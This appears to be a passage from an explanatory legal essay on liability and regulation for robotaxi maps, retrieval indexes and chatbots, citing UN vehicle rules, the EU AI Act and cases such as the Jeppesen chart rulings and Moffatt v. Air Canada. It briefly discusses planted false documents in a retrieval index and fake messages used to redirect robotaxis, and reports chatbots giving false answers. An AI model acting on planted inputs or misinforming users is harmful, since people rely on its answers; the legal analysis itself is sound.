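
If ignoring a real message does 50 times as much harm as obeying a fake one (an invented ratio), the company should obey unless it is more than 98% sure the message is fake. A hoaxer could exploit this rule to clear robotaxis from a district. The company can limit the damage by obeying immediately, then calling the agency on a number it already has.

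### Is a map update a software update?

Many countries outside the United States apply vehicle regulations negotiated at the United Nations. These require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 software updates. The European Union has required both for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

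Regulation 156 defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instructions". Read literally, this definition includes a map stored in the car. But a software update doesn't automatically need approval. The manufacturer must have a process to assess whether each update affects an approved system, changes a function or affects the vehicle's safe operation. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority.

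On this reading, a new restaurant on a navigation screen wouldn't need approval. A new HD map might, if the approved driving system relied on it and the update changed something the approval depended on. Correcting a single lane probably wouldn't, because the system would still work as approved, with better data. A live feed is harder to classify. A closure notice that the car reads and discards looks more like an input than a new version of the software. These are interpretations of the wording, and an approval authority could disagree.

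Regulation 155 covers checking where a message came from more clearly than California's rules do. Its annex lists forged messages and false satellite signals among the threats that manufacturers must consider, and the corresponding protection is for the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. The regulation also covers attacks on the manufacturer's servers and risks from suppliers. As with signed map updates, this check can't detect errors that were already in the message when the sender issued it.

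In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of newer UN rules on automated driving and sent it on for adoption. The draft takes a broader approach, relying on a safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use. This suits changing maps better than approving each version would, because an auditor can examine how quickly a company finds and corrects errors. How well it works depends on whether the auditor examines the map process as closely as the software.

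### The EU AI Act and the changing index

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that only answers questions about parental leave probably isn't high-risk. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle legislation, so its effect on robotaxis is mainly indirect.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. It mentions data poisoning by name, but describes it as manipulation of the training data, which doesn't include a false document in a retrieval index. Such a document fits better under another threat in the same article, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The article's general duty to resist manipulation should cover it in any case, so an operator that protected only its training data would probably not comply.

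Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Operators need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system. The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they don't cover an individual company's index.

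#### Could a new index be a "substantial modification"?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

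The Act doesn't mention retrieval indexes here, so applying the definition to them is a matter of interpretation. One argument against treating an index update as a modification is based on how the Act defines input data: data given to a system, or "directly acquired" by it, from which it produces an output. Retrieved passages fit this description well, so a new passage would be a new input to an unchanged system, much like a new job application.

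The opposing argument is that the index determines how the system behaves. Suppose a hiring assistant ranks applicants by a company's selection criteria, which it retrieves from an index. Replacing the criteria could change the ranking as much as retraining the model would. If the new criteria made the system less accurate than its documentation claimed, the change would affect compliance. It would be strange if that depended on whether the company stored the criteria in the model or in the index.

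A sensible reading is that routine updates within limits set out in the original assessment aren't substantial modifications. For instance, a provider could document that staff may revise job descriptions, that a fixed set of tests follows each revision, and that accuracy must stay above a stated level. Switching to a new encoder without planning for it, or adding documents so that the assistant also recommends dismissals, would be much more likely to count as substantial. The provider doesn't choose the change when someone plants a document, so that case would more naturally raise the question of whether the system's defences met Article 15.

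This reading gives providers a reason to plan for changes. It could also tempt them to describe the permitted changes so broadly that almost nothing needs a new assessment.

### Charts that courts treated as products

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the supplier of a map or document must pay. In American law, much depends on whether the item is a product. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. If the item is not a product, the injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the supplier owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care.

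The closest precedents concern Jeppesen, a company that turns government flight data into charts for pilots. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court considered a 1964 airliner crash near Las Vegas. The approach chart showed the route from above and from the side, apparently at the same scale, but the first view covered 15 miles and the second only three. Although all the words and numbers were correct, the court treated the chart as a defective product because pilots bought it for a picture they could understand at a glance, and the picture was misleading.

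In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Jeppesen argued that it was providing a service. Another appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a company that mass-produces and sells charts should bear the cost of accidents caused by their defects.

*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is the most relevant case for companies that republish other people's data. A cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska in 1973, killing its six crew members. The US government had designed the approach procedure, and Jeppesen, which published the chart, argued that it had merely drawn that procedure accurately. The court held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable. There was evidence that the company could have detected the error and had a way to ask the government to correct it.

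The same appeals court limited publishers' liability in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms that made them so ill they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because fear of strict liability could discourage people from publishing ideas. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It distinguished the Jeppesen cases by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass.

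The court's distinction is hard to draw, because a pilot reading a chart and a forager comparing a mushroom with a photograph both rely on published facts to make a dangerous decision. It makes more sense if it depends on how people use the information. A pilot in cloud has to act on the chart quickly and can't check it against the ground, while a reader at home can consult a second book.

### Where a map, an index and a web page might fall

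An HD map sold to carmakers most closely resembles Jeppesen's charts. It presents technical data in a standard form, the supplier sells many copies, and software acts on it within a fraction of a second. It contains few ideas that liability might suppress. A supplier could reply that the car has its own sensors and that the contract makes the carmaker responsible for checking the map. Those points may affect how the two companies share the cost, but they don't weaken the comparison. The issue matters less for Waymo, which makes its own maps, because an injured person can sue the company over the car's driving.

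Under *Brocklesby*, a mapping company that accurately copies an agency's closure feed might still be liable if the agency had entered the wrong ramp. Holding the agency strictly liable would be harder to justify, because it shares the data voluntarily and for free. If publishing the feed exposed the agency to lawsuits, it might stop, and cars would then have less warning of closures.

The passages in a retrieval index are mostly ordinary text, like the mushroom book, but the software that splits and ranks them is a technical tool, like a chart. If the software separates a safety rule from its exception and returns only the rule, the selection is misleading even though every word the model receives may be correct. The fault in the Las Vegas chart was also in the presentation. An injured person could therefore have a stronger product claim against the maker of the retrieval software than against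 the author of a passage.

An ordinary web page is closest to the mushroom book. Its author may have written it for human readers, without knowing that an assistant would use it, and usually has no contract with the assistant's operator. Strict liability for every mistaken page would discourage much useful writing. But fraud law applies to someone who publishes a false customer-service number to steal money, whether or not the page is a product.

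#### Navigation apps and AI answers

Courts have decided few cases about newer systems, and the outcomes vary. In *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a trial judge ruled that Google owed no duty of care to a woman who was hit by a car while following its walking directions along a road in Utah. The judge likened Google's map service to a publisher. In a later lawsuit against Google, the family of Philip Paxson, who died in 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina, alleges that people had reported the missing bridge to Google Maps years earlier. This negligence argument is stronger because a supplier that has received a specific warning has less excuse than one that failed to notice a change.

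In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted a page on the airline's website. The airline argued that the customer could have checked that page, but the tribunal found no reason why he should have known to trust one part of the website over another. It decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was a product. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose index contains an outdated policy.

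American rulings on chatbots don't yet settle who is responsible for a wrong source. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim over an accusation ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI had warned users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed, but distinguished the design from the ideas the app expressed. That distinction resembles the one between charts and books. It could do more for someone harmed by a retrieval system that never checked dates than for someone whose only complaint is that a retrieved page was false.

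EU legislation partly defines who is responsible for keeping a source correct. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

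A new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, but its introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. A manufacturer can therefore be liable when a faulty traffic feed under its control makes its product unsafe. An HD map could count as a component of the car on the same reasoning, although a supplier might argue that the map is only information. A page that an assistant finds on the open web would be much harder to bring under the directive, because the assistant's maker neither supplies nor controls the page.
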